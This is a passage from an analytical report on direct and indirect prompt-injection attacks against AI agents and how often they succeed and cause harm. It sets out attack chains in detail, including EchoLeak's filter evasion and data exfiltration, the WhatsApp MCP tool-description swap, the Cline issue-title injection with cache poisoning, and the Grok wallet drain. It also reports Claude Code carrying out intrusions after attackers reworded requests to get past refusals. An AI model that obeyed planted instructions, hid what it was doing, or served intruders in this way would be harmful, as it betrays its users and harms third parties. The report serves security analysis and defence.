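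Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes malicious sites that impersonate legitimate services. One campaign targeted coding agents with documentation for a fake Python library (Paganini, 2026, *Hidden Web Prompts Trick AI Agents Into Sending Money*). The other impersonated a cryptocurrency service. Both sets of attackers manipulated search rankings to make agents more likely to find their sites (Infosecurity Magazine, *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*). This makes the low rate of injections on popular sites less reassuring, because a new site can reach the top of the results for a narrow query.

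These cases are good evidence that some criminals now write for agents as well as people, but they give little indication of how common this is, because each company picked out examples. Khodayari and colleagues note that neither Google nor Unit 42 estimated how much of the web contains injections.

### Whether agents obey it

Khodayari and colleagues also tested 100 different injections they had found by asking 13 models to summarise the pages containing them. Each model received four versions of every page. The models obeyed the injections in 81 of 5,200 runs, or 1.6%. The rate was highest for small models that received the page as plain text (8.0%). Closed models, including OpenAI's GPT models, obeyed in 5 of 800 runs.

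Models obeyed most often overall when they received plain text (3.9%), probably because that format removes the signs that a passage was hidden. They almost never obeyed when they received the server's complete response (0.2%). But about a quarter of those runs ended in an error, mostly because the page was too long for the model, and an error isn't evidence that the agent resisted the attack.

If agents opened pages at random, which they don't, these results would imply about one successful injection for every 8 million pages read (one page in 124,000, multiplied by 1.6%). Most of these injections wouldn't do much harm if they worked. The models in the test could only write summaries, so obeying an injection meant something like switching to German. The test can't show whether an agent with a payment tool would have sent money.

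The companies that found more dangerous text have little evidence of victims. Unit 42 graded its cases by what the attacker wanted because it had limited ability to see which attacks worked. It knew of no confirmed case in which an attack like the one in the glasses advertisement had worked against a deployed system.

Attempted attacks like these can easily be misreported as financial losses. Cyber Security News reported that some agents made fraudulent payments in controlled tests of the attacks Zscaler had found. But according to OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents, the campaigns resulted in financial losses. A controlled test can show that a malicious page is able to fool an agent, but not that anyone lost money.

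### Attacks recorded by security filters

Lakera sells Lakera Guard, a filter that checks inputs to AI applications. The company analysed attacks from a 30-day period in late 2025. According to its *Q4 2025 AI Agent Security Trends*, nearly 60% were attempts to extract system instructions, which can reveal an agent's tools and the limits on its behaviour. The second-largest group was attempts to obtain restricted content, often by presenting the request as fiction or analysis.

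Most of these attempts were probably direct. Lakera's examples include messages asking the model to imagine that the user is a developer reviewing its configuration. Lakera also found instructions hidden in web pages and files, but described these as early signs of a trend.

The 60% figure may not represent attacks on real products. Lakera describes the data as production traffic in its summary, but explains in a longer article that the data also includes activity from Gandalf: Agent Breaker, a game in which people try to break agents. Players pursue the goals the game's designers set, and in a game about hidden instructions, nearly all players would be trying to extract them. Lakera doesn't report how much of the sample came from the game.

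Lakera also found that indirect attacks needed "significantly fewer attempts" than direct ones to succeed, but its public accounts contain no attack counts, success rates, or definition of an attempt or a success. The difference could also come from which attempts reach the filter. All of a user's failed messages pass through it, but someone who plants a web page may have tested 50 versions on their own account first, in which case only the finished one would reach the filter.

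Check Point Research, another security vendor, published more recent figures in its *AI Security Report 2026* (2026). Detections of long malicious prompts rose about fivefold between March and May 2026 and approached 1% of observed prompts in May, so the March rate must have been about 0.2%. Check Point interprets the rise as a sign of more indirect injection, because long prompts are more likely to contain web pages, documents or tool output.

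Prompt length is only a rough guide to whether an attack was direct or indirect, since a user can paste in a long jailbreak. The rise could also come from companies using agents to process more documents, which would increase the number of long prompts and detections even if the share of documents containing an attack stayed the same. Check Point's chart shows median rates but not the number of prompts or customers behind them, which isn't enough to tell whether this explains the rise.

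Some detections are probably mistakes too. If a hypothetical filter flagged 1% of all prompts and wrongly flagged 0.5% of harmless ones, about half of its detections would be false alarms. Check Point doesn't give its filter's error rate.

There is no corresponding figure for direct attacks. The closest is the detection rate for short malicious prompts, which Check Point describes as "broadly stable". Check Point Research also reports that the share of "high-risk prompts" doubled from 2% to 4% in a year, but these are cases where employees may have exposed sensitive data, not attacks on an AI system.

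Check Point's report also includes two figures from other companies. The security company GreyNoise recorded about 91,000 attack sessions against language-model systems in one quarter. Check Point discusses these alongside ordinary attacks on exposed servers, which don't require anyone to manipulate a model, so they count as neither direct nor indirect attacks. Microsoft found 50 cases in which 31 companies had put hidden instructions in "Summarize with AI" links. When a user clicked one of these links, the assistant received an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. This is an indirect attack because the company wrote the instruction.

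The sources also overlap, so some of the same evidence appears in more than one report. Check Point presents Lakera's finding about system instructions as the work of its own research team, and it cites both the web count by Khodayari and colleagues and Forcepoint's ten cases.

### A review that attacked no agents

In *AI Risk Quadrant for Agent Security*, Neelou, Malenkovich and Polyakov (2026) scored 100 agents using public information, without attacking them. Help Net Security's article on the review is titled *Only 11% of production agents pass the AI agent security bar* (2026), which could be misread to mean that researchers attacked real agents and most of them failed.

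Adversa AI's *AIRQ Introduction* explains the scoring. An automated system, itself made of AI agents, collects documentation, published vulnerabilities and security research for each product. It then scores the product's default settings, and people review any results the system flags. Each agent receives three scores: attack surface (*A*, from 1 to 10), the damage it could do if compromised (*B*, from 1 to 10) and defences (*D*, from 0 to 15). The overall score is:

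score = *B* × (*A* × *D*/7 + 5) / (*A* + 5)

A higher score is better. When *D* is 7, the formula reduces to *B*, so if two agents both have that level of defence, the one that could do more damage scores higher. This is deliberate, because the score is meant to reward capability that comes with adequate protection, but it makes the score a poor measure of how likely an agent is to be compromised.

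The 11% are agents with an attack surface of at least 5 and defences of at least 7. Another 33% also meet the defence threshold but have a smaller attack surface, so 44% of the agents are adequately defended by the review's own standard. The largest group, 40%, has a large attack surface and weak defences.

Even the defence scores partly measure how much a company publishes. An agent can't get full marks for a defence that outsiders can't verify, and Neelou and colleagues found no public evidence for 83% of claimed defences. Published vulnerabilities also worsen an agent's attack surface score, so a closely studied agent can look more dangerous than one that nobody has examined. Neelou and colleagues warn readers not to treat a clean record as proof of safety.

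Adversa AI, which sells security products, reports that 98% of the agents have all three parts of Willison's lethal trifecta. Neelou and colleagues conclude that a single hostile document could compromise almost any of them. The trifecta makes theft possible, but a document's success also depends on the model and its defences. In the contest described earlier, an agent that held a secret and read email from strangers withstood 6,000 attempts.

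Adversa AI's review also isn't enough to establish whether direct or indirect attacks are riskier. Its attack surface score weights external data at 14% and user input at 12%, but Adversa AI describes these weights as an editorial judgement.

### Attacks that the counts miss

A security vendor sees only the systems its customers have chosen to protect, which probably leaves out most personal assistants. Vendors' data is least complete for misuse. Check Point found that criminals who want AI help mostly use ordinary commercial models. Their messages go to the model's developer and never pass through the filter of a company like Lakera. Some use stolen accounts, so even the developer may attribute the activity to a legitimate customer. Vendors' figures therefore provide almost no evidence of how often people use agents to attack third parties.

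Filters and scans also find the kinds of attack their designers already know about. Khodayari and colleagues, Google and Forcepoint all began by searching for familiar phrases, such as ones telling a model to ignore its instructions. A false refund policy like those in the task-tampering experiments contains no such phrase. A site can also show a hostile page only to AI agents and a harmless one to an archive like Common Crawl. Google may therefore have found mostly crude planted text partly because it searched for crude text. Khodayari and colleagues call their count a lower bound.

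A filter's records can make careful attacks seem unimportant even when many of them succeed in getting through. Suppose a company receives 10,000 crude attacks and 500 careful ones, and its filter catches 95% of the crude attacks but only 20% of the careful ones. Careful attacks would make up about 1% of the 9,600 detections but 44% of the 900 attacks that get through.

Other biases inflate the counts. Companies test their own agents, researchers publish examples, and curious people try tricks they have read about, all of which can look like attacks. For example, Unit 42's article on planted text contains a notice telling AI agents not to follow the examples in it, and a scan has to distinguish that kind of instruction from a malicious one.

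Successful attacks are the hardest to count, especially indirect ones, because neither the vendor nor the victim may notice that anything happened.

### Frequency and harm

Direct attempts were probably more common in Lakera's sample, and Check Point's data suggest that indirect attempts grew quickly in the spring of 2026. Planted instructions are rare on the open web and mostly harmless, though criminals have begun to use them. These findings do not establish which route now produces more attempts across all deployed agents. To determine that, operators would need to report attempts by route, along with the number of user messages and outside documents their agents processed.

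The link between attempts and harm is even weaker. Suppose a company's agents process a million prompts in a month and a filter flags 1% of them, Check Point's figure for May. If all 10,000 are real indirect attacks and the filter catches 90% of such attacks, about 1,100 others reach the agents. About two of those would succeed at the 0.21% rate that OpenAI reports for GPT-6 Astra, and about 280 would succeed at the 25.2% average that Zhao and colleagues measured for text planted in files.

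The number of successful attacks can therefore differ by a factor of more than a hundred at the same detection rate, and the loss per success may differ too.

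## Documented incidents and the harm they caused

Incident records are the only direct evidence of the loss per successful attack, the last term in the risk formula. There are few such records, and several of the best-known incidents had no victims.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) sorts evidence into three grades so that readers don't mistake experiments for incidents. The grades are attacks that researchers construct and measure in a test, insecure behaviour in an unmodified product, and confirmed compromises outside the laboratory. News coverage doesn't raise an event's grade. Confirmed compromises can cause large financial losses or none, so it also helps to separate exploitation by attackers from measured losses. That gives four levels: demonstration, confirmed flaw, exploitation and measured loss.

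### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that can read an employee's email and files. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security built an attack, later named EchoLeak, that could steal data from it with a single email. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, reconstruct how the attack got past Microsoft's defences:

1. Microsoft used a classifier to detect planted instructions. The researchers worded theirs as a routine business request to the human recipient, and the classifier missed them.
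2. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, Copilot retrieved the email along with internal documents. Following the planted instructions, it put confidential data into a web address in its answer. Copilot's software removed external links written in the usual format, but not links written in a less common one.
3. A link leaks nothing until somebody clicks it. The researchers therefore had Copilot produce an image with that address, because the employee's software loads images automatically.
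4. The software blocked images from unapproved sites. One approved address belonged to a Microsoft Teams service that fetches other web pages, so the researchers routed the request through it, and the service passed the data on to their server.

The employee would have seen at most a broken image. The email also contained an instruction for Copilot not to mention the email, so the answer would not have revealed the source.

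Aim Security reported EchoLeak privately, Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, and both published in June. Microsoft said it had no evidence that anyone had used the attack against customers. This carries some weight because the stolen data would have passed through a Microsoft service and may have left a record there. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first "real-world" exploit of its kind, meaning that it worked on a product in commercial use. More than 10,000 businesses had adopted Copilot by mid-2024, so the possible loss was large, but no loss has been recorded. Matsuoka likewise knows of no victims of EchoLeak or of ShadowLeak, a similar flaw in ChatGPT's research agent.

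### The WhatsApp demonstration

In April 2025, the security company Invariant Labs showed that an agent could leak a user's WhatsApp messages because of a tool it never called. The company's *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025) describes an agent in the code editor Cursor that was connected to a trusted MCP server for reading and sending WhatsApp messages. The agent was also connected to the attacker's MCP server, which offered a tool that returned a fact of the day.

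When the user installed the attacker's server, its tool had an innocent description, and the user approved the tool. The second time the server started, it supplied a different description, and Cursor didn't notify the user. The new description contained instructions for the agent to redirect outgoing WhatsApp messages to the attacker's number and attach the chats it had already read.

Cursor showed the user a confirmation dialog before sending each message, but this gave little protection. The dialog displayed an unfamiliar phone number and what looked like a short greeting. The stolen chats were further along the same line, and the user had to scroll sideways to see them.

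Two days later, Invariant Labs added a version that needed no malicious server. The attacker only had to send the user a WhatsApp message, which the agent read when it listed recent chats. The original text failed until the researchers adapted it to look like part of the tool's output. This version leaked contacts instead of chats. Invariant Labs found this attack slightly harder to carry out and suggested models may give tool outputs less authority than tool descriptions. Sakib and colleagues later found that this depends on the model.

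Both versions are demonstrations, and neither had a victim.

### The Cline release

Cline is an open-source coding agent that, according to its makers, has 5 million installations. In December 2025, its maintainers added a second agent, built on Claude, to sort new issues (bug reports and requests) on the project's GitHub page. According to Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026), any GitHub user could open an issue, and the second agent could run shell commands when analysing it.

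The security researcher Adnan Khan found that this exposed Cline's releases. Khan explains in *Clinejection* (adnanthekhan, 2026) that the software copied each issue's title straight into the agent's prompt. On a copy of the project, Khan tested titles written to look like error messages, and in every test the agent installed a package containing Khan's code.

That code had few permissions of its own, so an attacker needed another step. GitHub keeps a cache of downloaded components that a project's automated jobs reuse. The issue-sorting job shared its cache with the job that published Cline's nightly test version. An attacker could push out the real components by filling the cache with more than 10 gigabytes of junk, then put altered ones in their place. The nightly job would load these and run the attacker's code with access to the tokens that authorise new releases.

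Khan reported the flaw on 1 January 2026 and tried several more times to reach Cline. The company removed the agent within 30 minutes of Khan's public post on 9 February, but its staff deleted the wrong token and left an exposed one active. On 17 February, someone used that token to publish a version of Cline's command-line program that also installed OpenClaw. That version stayed available for about eight hours.

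There is good evidence that the intrusion began with the agent. Khan found signs of a poisoned cache in nightly jobs that failed between 31 January and 3 February, before the public post. He thought the issue-sorting agent was the most obvious way in. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (2026) traces the entry to issue 8904, which had an injection in its title. Cline confirms the vulnerability and the compromised token but doesn't identify the issue.

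Cline reports that the release contained no malicious code, that nobody accessed user data, and that OpenClaw poses no security risk. The last claim is generous, given OpenClaw's access to its owner's computer and its weaknesses in LivePI. Nobody has reported a loss, but the outcome could have been much worse because the flaw also exposed the tokens for Cline's code-editor extension until Cline replaced them on 9 February.

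The attack counts as indirect because the agent worked for Cline's maintainers and the attacker wrote a title that the agent had to read. However, the title was in the agent's prompt, not in a tool's output.

Other projects had similar flaws. SmarterArticles' *Your AI Agent Will Be Compromised* (2026) describes how Rein Daelman of Aikido Security used an issue to extract access keys from the repository of Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent. Google patched the flaw within four days.

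### Later indirect cases

Most of the later reports describe ways to attack agents, without known victims. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) covers four pieces of research from ten days in July 2026, with targets ranging from a browser assistant to an agent's memory. In one, Manifold Security found that any other browser extension could forge a user's click to start one of nine built-in tasks in Claude for Chrome. Claude could then read the user's Gmail, documents and calendar, silently if the user had allowed it to act without asking. The attack didn't depend on the model obeying planted text, because Claude for Chrome failed to check whether the click was real.

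In October, *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported an attack through the instruction file AGENTS.md. The report is evidence that the method works, but not that anyone suffered a loss. In December, Alibaba Cloud admitted that its service had returned text asking customers' agents for details of their computers and instructions. *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (The Hacker News, 2026) found no sign that any agent had complied.

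### Customer-facing agents

In spring 2026, attackers took over other people's Instagram accounts by using the AI assistant that Meta runs to help users who have lost access. Krebs on Security (2026) describes the method from a video that pro-Iranian hackers released. The attacker connected from an internet address near the victim's home town, requested a password reset and chose to chat with the assistant. The attacker asked it to link the account to a new email address. The assistant sent a code to that address, and the attacker used the code to reset the password. The hackers said the method failed on accounts with multi-factor login, which requires a second proof of identity.

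Attackers defaced the Instagram accounts of the Obama White House and a senior member of the US Space Force. They also claimed to have taken short account names with a resale value of more than half a million dollars. Meta reported that 20,225 people were affected in a filing with the Office of the Maine Attorney General (2026). The attackers may have entered fewer accounts than that, since Meta told users only of possible access in its *Notice of security incident* (2026).

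It is debatable whether the attackers manipulated the agent at all. According to TechRadar's *Meta reveals over 20,000 Instagram accounts hacked and stolen* (2026), Meta maintains that the support tool worked as intended and blames a bug in a separate piece of code in its account recovery system. If so, the attackers needed no clever wording, and a model better at resisting persuasion might not have stopped them.

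The case still fits the definition of a direct attack, because the attackers posed as ordinary users and got the agent to do something only the account's owner should be able to request. It is also a confused deputy problem. The group-chat attacks in LivePI exploited missing access control too, so counting those as indirect attacks while leaving this one out would be inconsistent.

Researchers have found similar weaknesses at other companies. Heaton (2026), in *Your chatbot can email people on your behalf. Who checked that?*, reports that Inti De Ceukelaire of Intigriti, which runs bug bounty programmes, spent a few weekends testing customer-service chatbots and earned more than $50,000 in rewards. Some chatbots could email a transcript of the conversation. De Ceukelaire forged an email's sender address so that a request seemed to come from a real customer, and got the chatbot to send what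 amounted to a phishing email from the company's own address. Companies normally pay for flaws they accept as genuine, so these can probably be treated as confirmed. The rewards don't measure any losses to customers.

The clearest financial loss involved two agents, Bankrbot and xAI's chatbot Grok. Bankrbot carries out cryptocurrency transactions, and its service, Bankr, had automatically created a wallet for Grok's X account. In May 2026, an attacker gave the wallet a digital collectible that unlocked its transfer tools, then sent Grok a message in Morse code. Grok's reply apparently contained the decoded instruction, which Bankrbot treated as an order from the wallet's owner. OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026) values the transferred tokens at $150,000 to $200,000. BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet* reports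 that Bankr has recovered about 80% of the funds, which would leave a loss of roughly $30,000 to $40,000.

This attack is hard to classify as direct or indirect. It began as a direct attack on Grok, since anyone on X can send Grok a message. For Bankrbot, it was closer to an indirect attack, because the attacker wasn't the user whose wallet Bankrbot managed.

### Misuse in intrusions and extortion

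The first case study in Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes a criminal who used Claude Code to steal data and extort the victims. The attacks affected at least 17 organisations within about a month (The Japan Times, 2025), including government bodies, health care providers, emergency services and religious institutions. The criminal demanded between $75,000 and $500,000 in cryptocurrency. The attacks also exposed medical and financial records, which harmed people whether or not anyone paid.

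Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) describes a group, GTG-1002, that Anthropic believes is sponsored by the Chinese state. The group used Claude Code to target about 30 technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Only some of the intrusions succeeded, according to The Hacker News' *Automated Cyber Espionage Campaign* (2025). The attackers told Claude that they worked for a cybersecurity firm and were doing defensive tests. Claude then carried out 80% to 90% of the operation, according to *Anthropic Disrupts First Documented Case of Large-Scale AI-Orchestrated Cyberattack*, by the law firm Paul, Weiss.

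An intrusion into Mexican government systems began the following month. The attacker wrote to Claude in Spanish and told it to act as an elite hacker in a bug bounty programme. Ahmed (2026) notes in *AI Let An Amateur Hacker Breach 14 Companies With Incredibly Simple Prompts* that this cover story helped the attacker steal government data.

The most detailed record exists because an intruder made the mistake of copying Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex onto someone else's server. The owner noticed, downloaded the intruder's whole working directory and gave it to the research group OALABS. Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026) describes what the group found in more than 1,000 recorded sessions.

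The attacker mostly gave vague orders, such as to scout a target. Claude looked for exposed services, wrote code to exploit them, and collected data and passwords. The sessions document breaches of at least 14 companies. After each success, Claude wrote a report estimating how much the stolen data was worth. The logs contain no proof that the attacker made money.

Claude flagged policy violations only nine times and Codex once. Most of these flags came when the attacker asked how to profit from the data, which doesn't look like part of a legitimate test. The attacker got around most of them by rewording the request, usually claiming to be doing authorised security exercises or research. The Claude installation was stolen from a software developer.

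In the last three cases, the attackers told nearly the same lie, that they were authorised to search for weaknesses. In DTap, attack software had to disguise harmful requests, but these attackers needed only a claim that thousands of security professionals can make truthfully. OALABS's researchers doubt that a model can reliably tell attackers from those professionals. They think that refusing more requests would hurt defenders more than attackers, who could switch to less restrictive models.

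It is harder to judge how much of the harm the agents caused. A state-sponsored espionage group might well have broken into some of its targets without Claude. The OALABS case is stronger evidence that an attack's success can depend on the agent, since the researchers concluded that the agent supplied most of the technical skill the attacker seemed to lack.

Developers have since reported more misuse. Malpedia, a catalogue of malware research, lists 37 group identifiers for Anthropic's September 2026 misuse report. This isn't a count of intrusions, because a company can track a group for other kinds of misuse and may stop it before it does any damage. In August, OpenAI banned accounts linked to romance fraud, fake investments and police impersonation in Cambodia, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT*. Such scams harm people, but they don't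 require an agent that uses tools, so they reveal little about agent security.

### The two records compared

The main cases are:

| Date | Product | Route | Strength of evidence | Victims | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January–June 2025 | Microsoft 365 Copilot (EchoLeak) | Indirect | Confirmed flaw | None known | None known |
| April 2025 | Cursor with WhatsApp tools | Indirect | Demonstration | None | None |
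| February 2026 | Cline's issue-sorting agent | Indirect | Exploitation | People who installed one release | Unrequested software |
| May 2026 | Grok and Bankrbot | Mixed | Measured loss | Wallet holder | $150,000–$200,000 taken, about 80% returned |
| April–May 2026 | Instagram support assistant | Direct | Exploitation, victims counted | 20,225 people | Possible account access, some defacement |
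| Reported September 2026 | Several support chatbots | Direct | Confirmed flaws | None known | None known |
| Reported August 2025 | Claude Code | Direct (misuse) | Exploitation | At least 17 organisations | Stolen records, ransom demands |
| September 2025 | Claude Code | Direct (misuse) | Exploitation | Some of about 30 targets | Espionage |
| From December 2025 | Claude | Direct (misuse) | Exploitation | Mexican government | Stolen data |
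| Reported June 2026 | Claude Code and Codex | Direct (misuse) | Exploitation | At least 14 companies | Stolen data and passwords |

If misuse counts as a direct attack, direct attacks have clearly caused more recorded harm than indirect ones. The August 2025 and June 2026 cases alone involved at least 31 organisations, assuming that none appears in both. The conclusion holds if any one case is left out. Even if only one of those 31 data thefts would have failed without an agent, that theft would probably still be worse than the known harm from the Cline release.

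With misuse excluded, direct attacks still account for more of the documented harm, but only because of the Instagram case. If we accept Meta's explanation and treat that case as an ordinary software bug, little evidence remains on either side: some confirmed flaws, an unwanted program on some developers' computers, and a cryptocurrency theft that was partly direct and partly indirect. Reasonable people could therefore draw opposite conclusions, depending on how they classify the missing email address check in the Instagram case.

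In some incidents, agents did harm with no attacker involved, so these count as neither direct nor indirect attacks. Examples include the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face that OpenAI investigated and the incidents that Anthropic traced to a misconfigured security test.

The cases fit some of the earlier predictions for different kinds of agent. Misuse of general agents has caused the worst incidents, and the largest case involving a customer-service agent was a direct attack. The Cline attack fits the prediction that a popular package could expose many coding agents' users at once, though it caused little loss because the attacker installed something harmless. The prediction for personal assistants remains untested because the two best-known attacks on them, EchoLeak and the WhatsApp demonstration, had no known victims.

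These incidents are too few to be good evidence about rare disasters. If the person with Cline's token had published a program that stole passwords, the recorded harm from indirect attacks could be much greater, even though the agent's vulnerability and the attacker's method would have been the same.

### Which incidents become public

Many published reports of indirect attacks describe flaws that had no victims, while many reports of misuse describe real victims, because different people report the two kinds of attack. Security researchers can test a product for indirect flaws on their own accounts, and they gain bounties, customers or reputation by publishing what they find. They can't ethically break into a hospital to show that misuse works. Model developers are well placed to detect misuse of their own services because they can see what users ask for, but they also choose which cases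 to publish and may prefer those they stopped.

Many of the cases with victims became public through unusual circumstances. Cline's release was in a public registry. Anyone can usually see cryptocurrency transfers on the ledger. Meta filed a breach notice with a state authority, and OALABS got its logs because the attacker left them on another person's server. A customer who talks a shop's agent into an undeserved refund leaves no public trace, and the shop has little reason to announce it.

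Even an operator with full access to the conversations can miss direct attacks. Meta's filing dates the breach from 17 April, but Meta didn't discover it until 31 May, the day instructions began to spread on Telegram. After an indirect attack like EchoLeak, a company might find its data for sale and wrongly blame a stolen password.

Nobody knows the real detection rates for the two kinds of attack, and unequal rates could reverse the ranking. Suppose that in a year there are 200 thefts through planted text and 25 intrusions through misuse, and that investigators identify 2% of the thefts and 40% of the intrusions. The public record would contain 4 indirect attacks and 10 cases of misuse, although indirect attacks were eight times as common.

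Undetected harm is probably limited, though. Thieves usually have to use what they steal, by demanding a ransom, emptying an account or selling the data, and victims notice. Investigators have also known about indirect injection since 2023 and have good reason to look for it. If planted text had caused many large losses, at least a few investigations should have traced one to an agent. The lack of such cases is moderate evidence that large losses from indirect attacks have been uncommon. It is much weaker evidence about small losses, such as a leaked contact list or a biased product recommendation, which a victim may not notice or bother to investigate.

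## Rankings and judgements by security bodies and developers

Security bodies have to advise companies before the incident record is complete, so they rank threats largely by expert judgement. Many put prompt injection at or near the top, but few compare direct and indirect attacks. The most explicit claim that indirect attacks are the leading threat comes from a summary of replies to a government consultation, in which the government had told respondents not to write about misuse.

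### OWASP's list for language-model applications

OWASP, a non-profit foundation, publishes free guidance on software security. It has ranked prompt injection first in all three editions of its list of the ten most serious risks to applications built on language models. The newest edition is the OWASP GenAI Security Project's *OWASP GenAI LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), released on 3 August.

The first-place entry covers direct and indirect attacks together. Respan (2026), a company that sells security tests for agents, says the entry applies whether the hostile input comes from a user, a retrieved document, a tool's output, an image, an audio track or the agent's memory.

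The other entries don't separate the routes either. Hidden context exposure, in eighth place, includes extracting an application's system prompt, which mainly users attempt. Data and model poisoning, in fifth, includes corrupting documents that the application retrieves, which third parties do more often than users. Sensitive information disclosure, in second, can happen by either route or without an attacker. None of the ten entries is specifically about a user who uses an agent to attack outsiders.

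Earlier editions relied on a vote among practitioners. For 2026, the project's leaders also collected records of 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of harm caused by AI. The security vendor ReversingLabs reports that classifiers sorted the 6,639 records that had enough detail. The leaders gave the vote three-quarters of the weight and the incidents one-quarter, so that a single noisy year of data couldn't overturn the practitioners' judgement.

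Prompt injection would not have made the top ten on incidents alone, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. The vote kept it in first place, probably by a wide margin. The project more likely combined scores of some kind than ranks, because averaging the ranks, with 75% of the weight on the vote, could have put another risk first. For example, if sensitive information disclosure ranked second both in the vote and by incidents, its average would have been 2. Prompt injection, first in the vote and at best eleventh by incidents, would have averaged at least 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5.

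OWASP explains the low incident count by saying that security teams work hard to stop prompt injection, so fewer clean exploits reach public databases. This is possible, but the count would also be low if few attackers tried prompt injection or few victims noticed it. The way incidents are classified may also affect the count. EchoLeak, for example, would fit several of the top entries, and classifying it by outcome would put it under disclosure.

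Steve Wilson, who founded the list, told ReversingLabs that attackers are improving their injections faster than models are learning to detect them. If Wilson is right, more resistant models can't be the main reason for the low count. The count might instead be low because agents are limited in what they can do, or because attacks are going unrecorded. The project could test its explanation by comparing well-defended applications with poorly defended ones. If defences are keeping the count down, the poorly defended ones should have many more recorded injections for the same amount of use.

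Misinformation, meaning false output that a person or program acts on, had the largest gap between its rank in the practitioner vote and its rank in the incident data. It was near the bottom of the vote but near the top of the incident data, and it finished seventh. Practitioners may underrate ordinary mistakes compared with attacks, although mistakes are also easier to notice and report.

### OWASP's list for agents

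OWASP has a separate list for agents, which *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) introduced in December 2025. The OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026) announced several new resources in September 2026, including a standard for controlling agents, but no new edition of this list.

Agent goal hijack ranks first on OWASP's list of AI agent risks. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* summarises it as malicious content that alters an agent's objectives or decisions. Such content could come from a user, but Sotiropoulos and colleagues give EchoLeak, an indirect attack, as their example. Several lower entries also mostly concern third-party material, such as poisoned memory, compromised tools and forged messages between agents.

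The list leans towards indirect attacks partly because of how it defines its leading risk, goal hijack. The definition doesn't fit misuse well, because a user who directs a coding agent to break into a company hasn't diverted the agent from its user's goal.

Sotiropoulos and colleagues describe hundreds of contributors, thousands of comments and a board of expert reviewers, but no vote or scoring method. Goal hijack could be ranked first because it is common, damaging, or the starting point for many other attacks. They write that the listed dangers "are not theoretical risks". EchoLeak worked on a commercial product but had no known victims.

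### Government bodies

The *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents*, issued in January 2026 by NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes three sources of risk without ranking them: hostile data, with indirect prompt injection as the example; backdoors deliberately placed in a model; and uncompromised models that pursue the wrong objectives. For misuse, CAISI refers developers to a separate NIST document, and it asked respondents not to comment on the use of agents to carry out cyberattacks.

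CAISI received more than 80 substantive comments. *Securing AI Agent Systems*, a summary of them by the Technology Policy Institute, a US think tank, calls indirect prompt injection "the consensus #1 threat". This is weak evidence that indirect attacks are the larger risk, because CAISI had suggested indirect injection to its respondents and excluded the most harmful kind of direct attack. The summary also doesn't include a count of how many respondents ranked the threats. In the comments it cites under that heading, respondents mainly argue that agents need at least one fixed control outside the model.

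In *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations*, NIST staff Riggs, Hamin and colleagues (2026) report wide agreement that agents bring new security threats and that these threats discourage adoption. They do not name a leading threat in the abstract.

CAISI calls indirect injection a key area of focus in its own research. It found DeepSeek's models easier to hijack than leading US models, and in some cases they sent phishing emails, ran malware or gave away login details. This comparison shows which models are weaker against planted text, not whether planted text is a bigger threat than hostile users. CAISI's focus doesn't show that either, since an agency may focus on one problem simply because it deals with another elsewhere.

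The UK National Cyber Security Centre's warning about prompt injection is a signed blog post by David C, not a formal comparison of threats. Its main example is an indirect attack, a CV with a hidden instruction. David C cites OWASP's ranking of prompt injection in first place but doesn't discuss whether hostile users pose a larger or smaller risk than indirect attacks.

SQL injection, an attack that slips commands into a website's database queries, peaked around 2010, after developers had built databases into many websites without protecting them. In the article, David C predicts a similar wave of breaches if companies put language models into most applications with as little care. The small number of recorded losses so far doesn't contradict this prediction, since the harm would come later. The comparison suggests that losses could grow quickly, but not whether direct or indirect attacks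 would cause more of them.

The Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit that campaigns on risks from AI, told CAISI that indirect prompt injection has no analogue in conventional security. That seems too strong, because David C compares prompt injection to the decades-old confused deputy problem, and poisoned memory resembles stored cross-site scripting. Novelty is also a poor guide to risk. The intruders who falsely told Claude they had permission to test a network used a very old kind of lie, but they had far more known victims than EchoLeak.

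### Developers

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. Its *FMF Response to CAISI RFI on Agentic Security* (2026) lists four main security concerns, beginning with "rogue action", meaning unintended, harmful or forbidden behaviour by an agent. It describes prompt injection as a core driver of rogue action and as currently unsolved.

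OpenAI has taken a similar position on agents that browse the web. *Public Comment Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), by the US think tank FDD, cites a December 2025 CyberScoop article whose headline reports OpenAI as saying that prompt injection may never be "solved" for browser agents such as its Atlas. This doesn't show that prompt injection is the larger risk, since developers haven't solved jailbreaks either.

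Developers' practices suggest that they take both direct and indirect attacks seriously. OpenAI trains its models against both. Anthropic vets organisations that want its less restricted model, a precaution that makes sense only if the company considers misuse a major risk.

According to the Technology Policy Institute, Anthropic and Microsoft also told CAISI that official US definitions of a security incident don't fit cases where an authorised agent causes harm. A hijacked email assistant uses access that its owner gave it, and a support agent that pays an undeserved refund uses access that its operator gave it. Companies that apply the existing definitions may therefore leave both direct and indirect attacks out of their records.

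### Advice that applies to both routes

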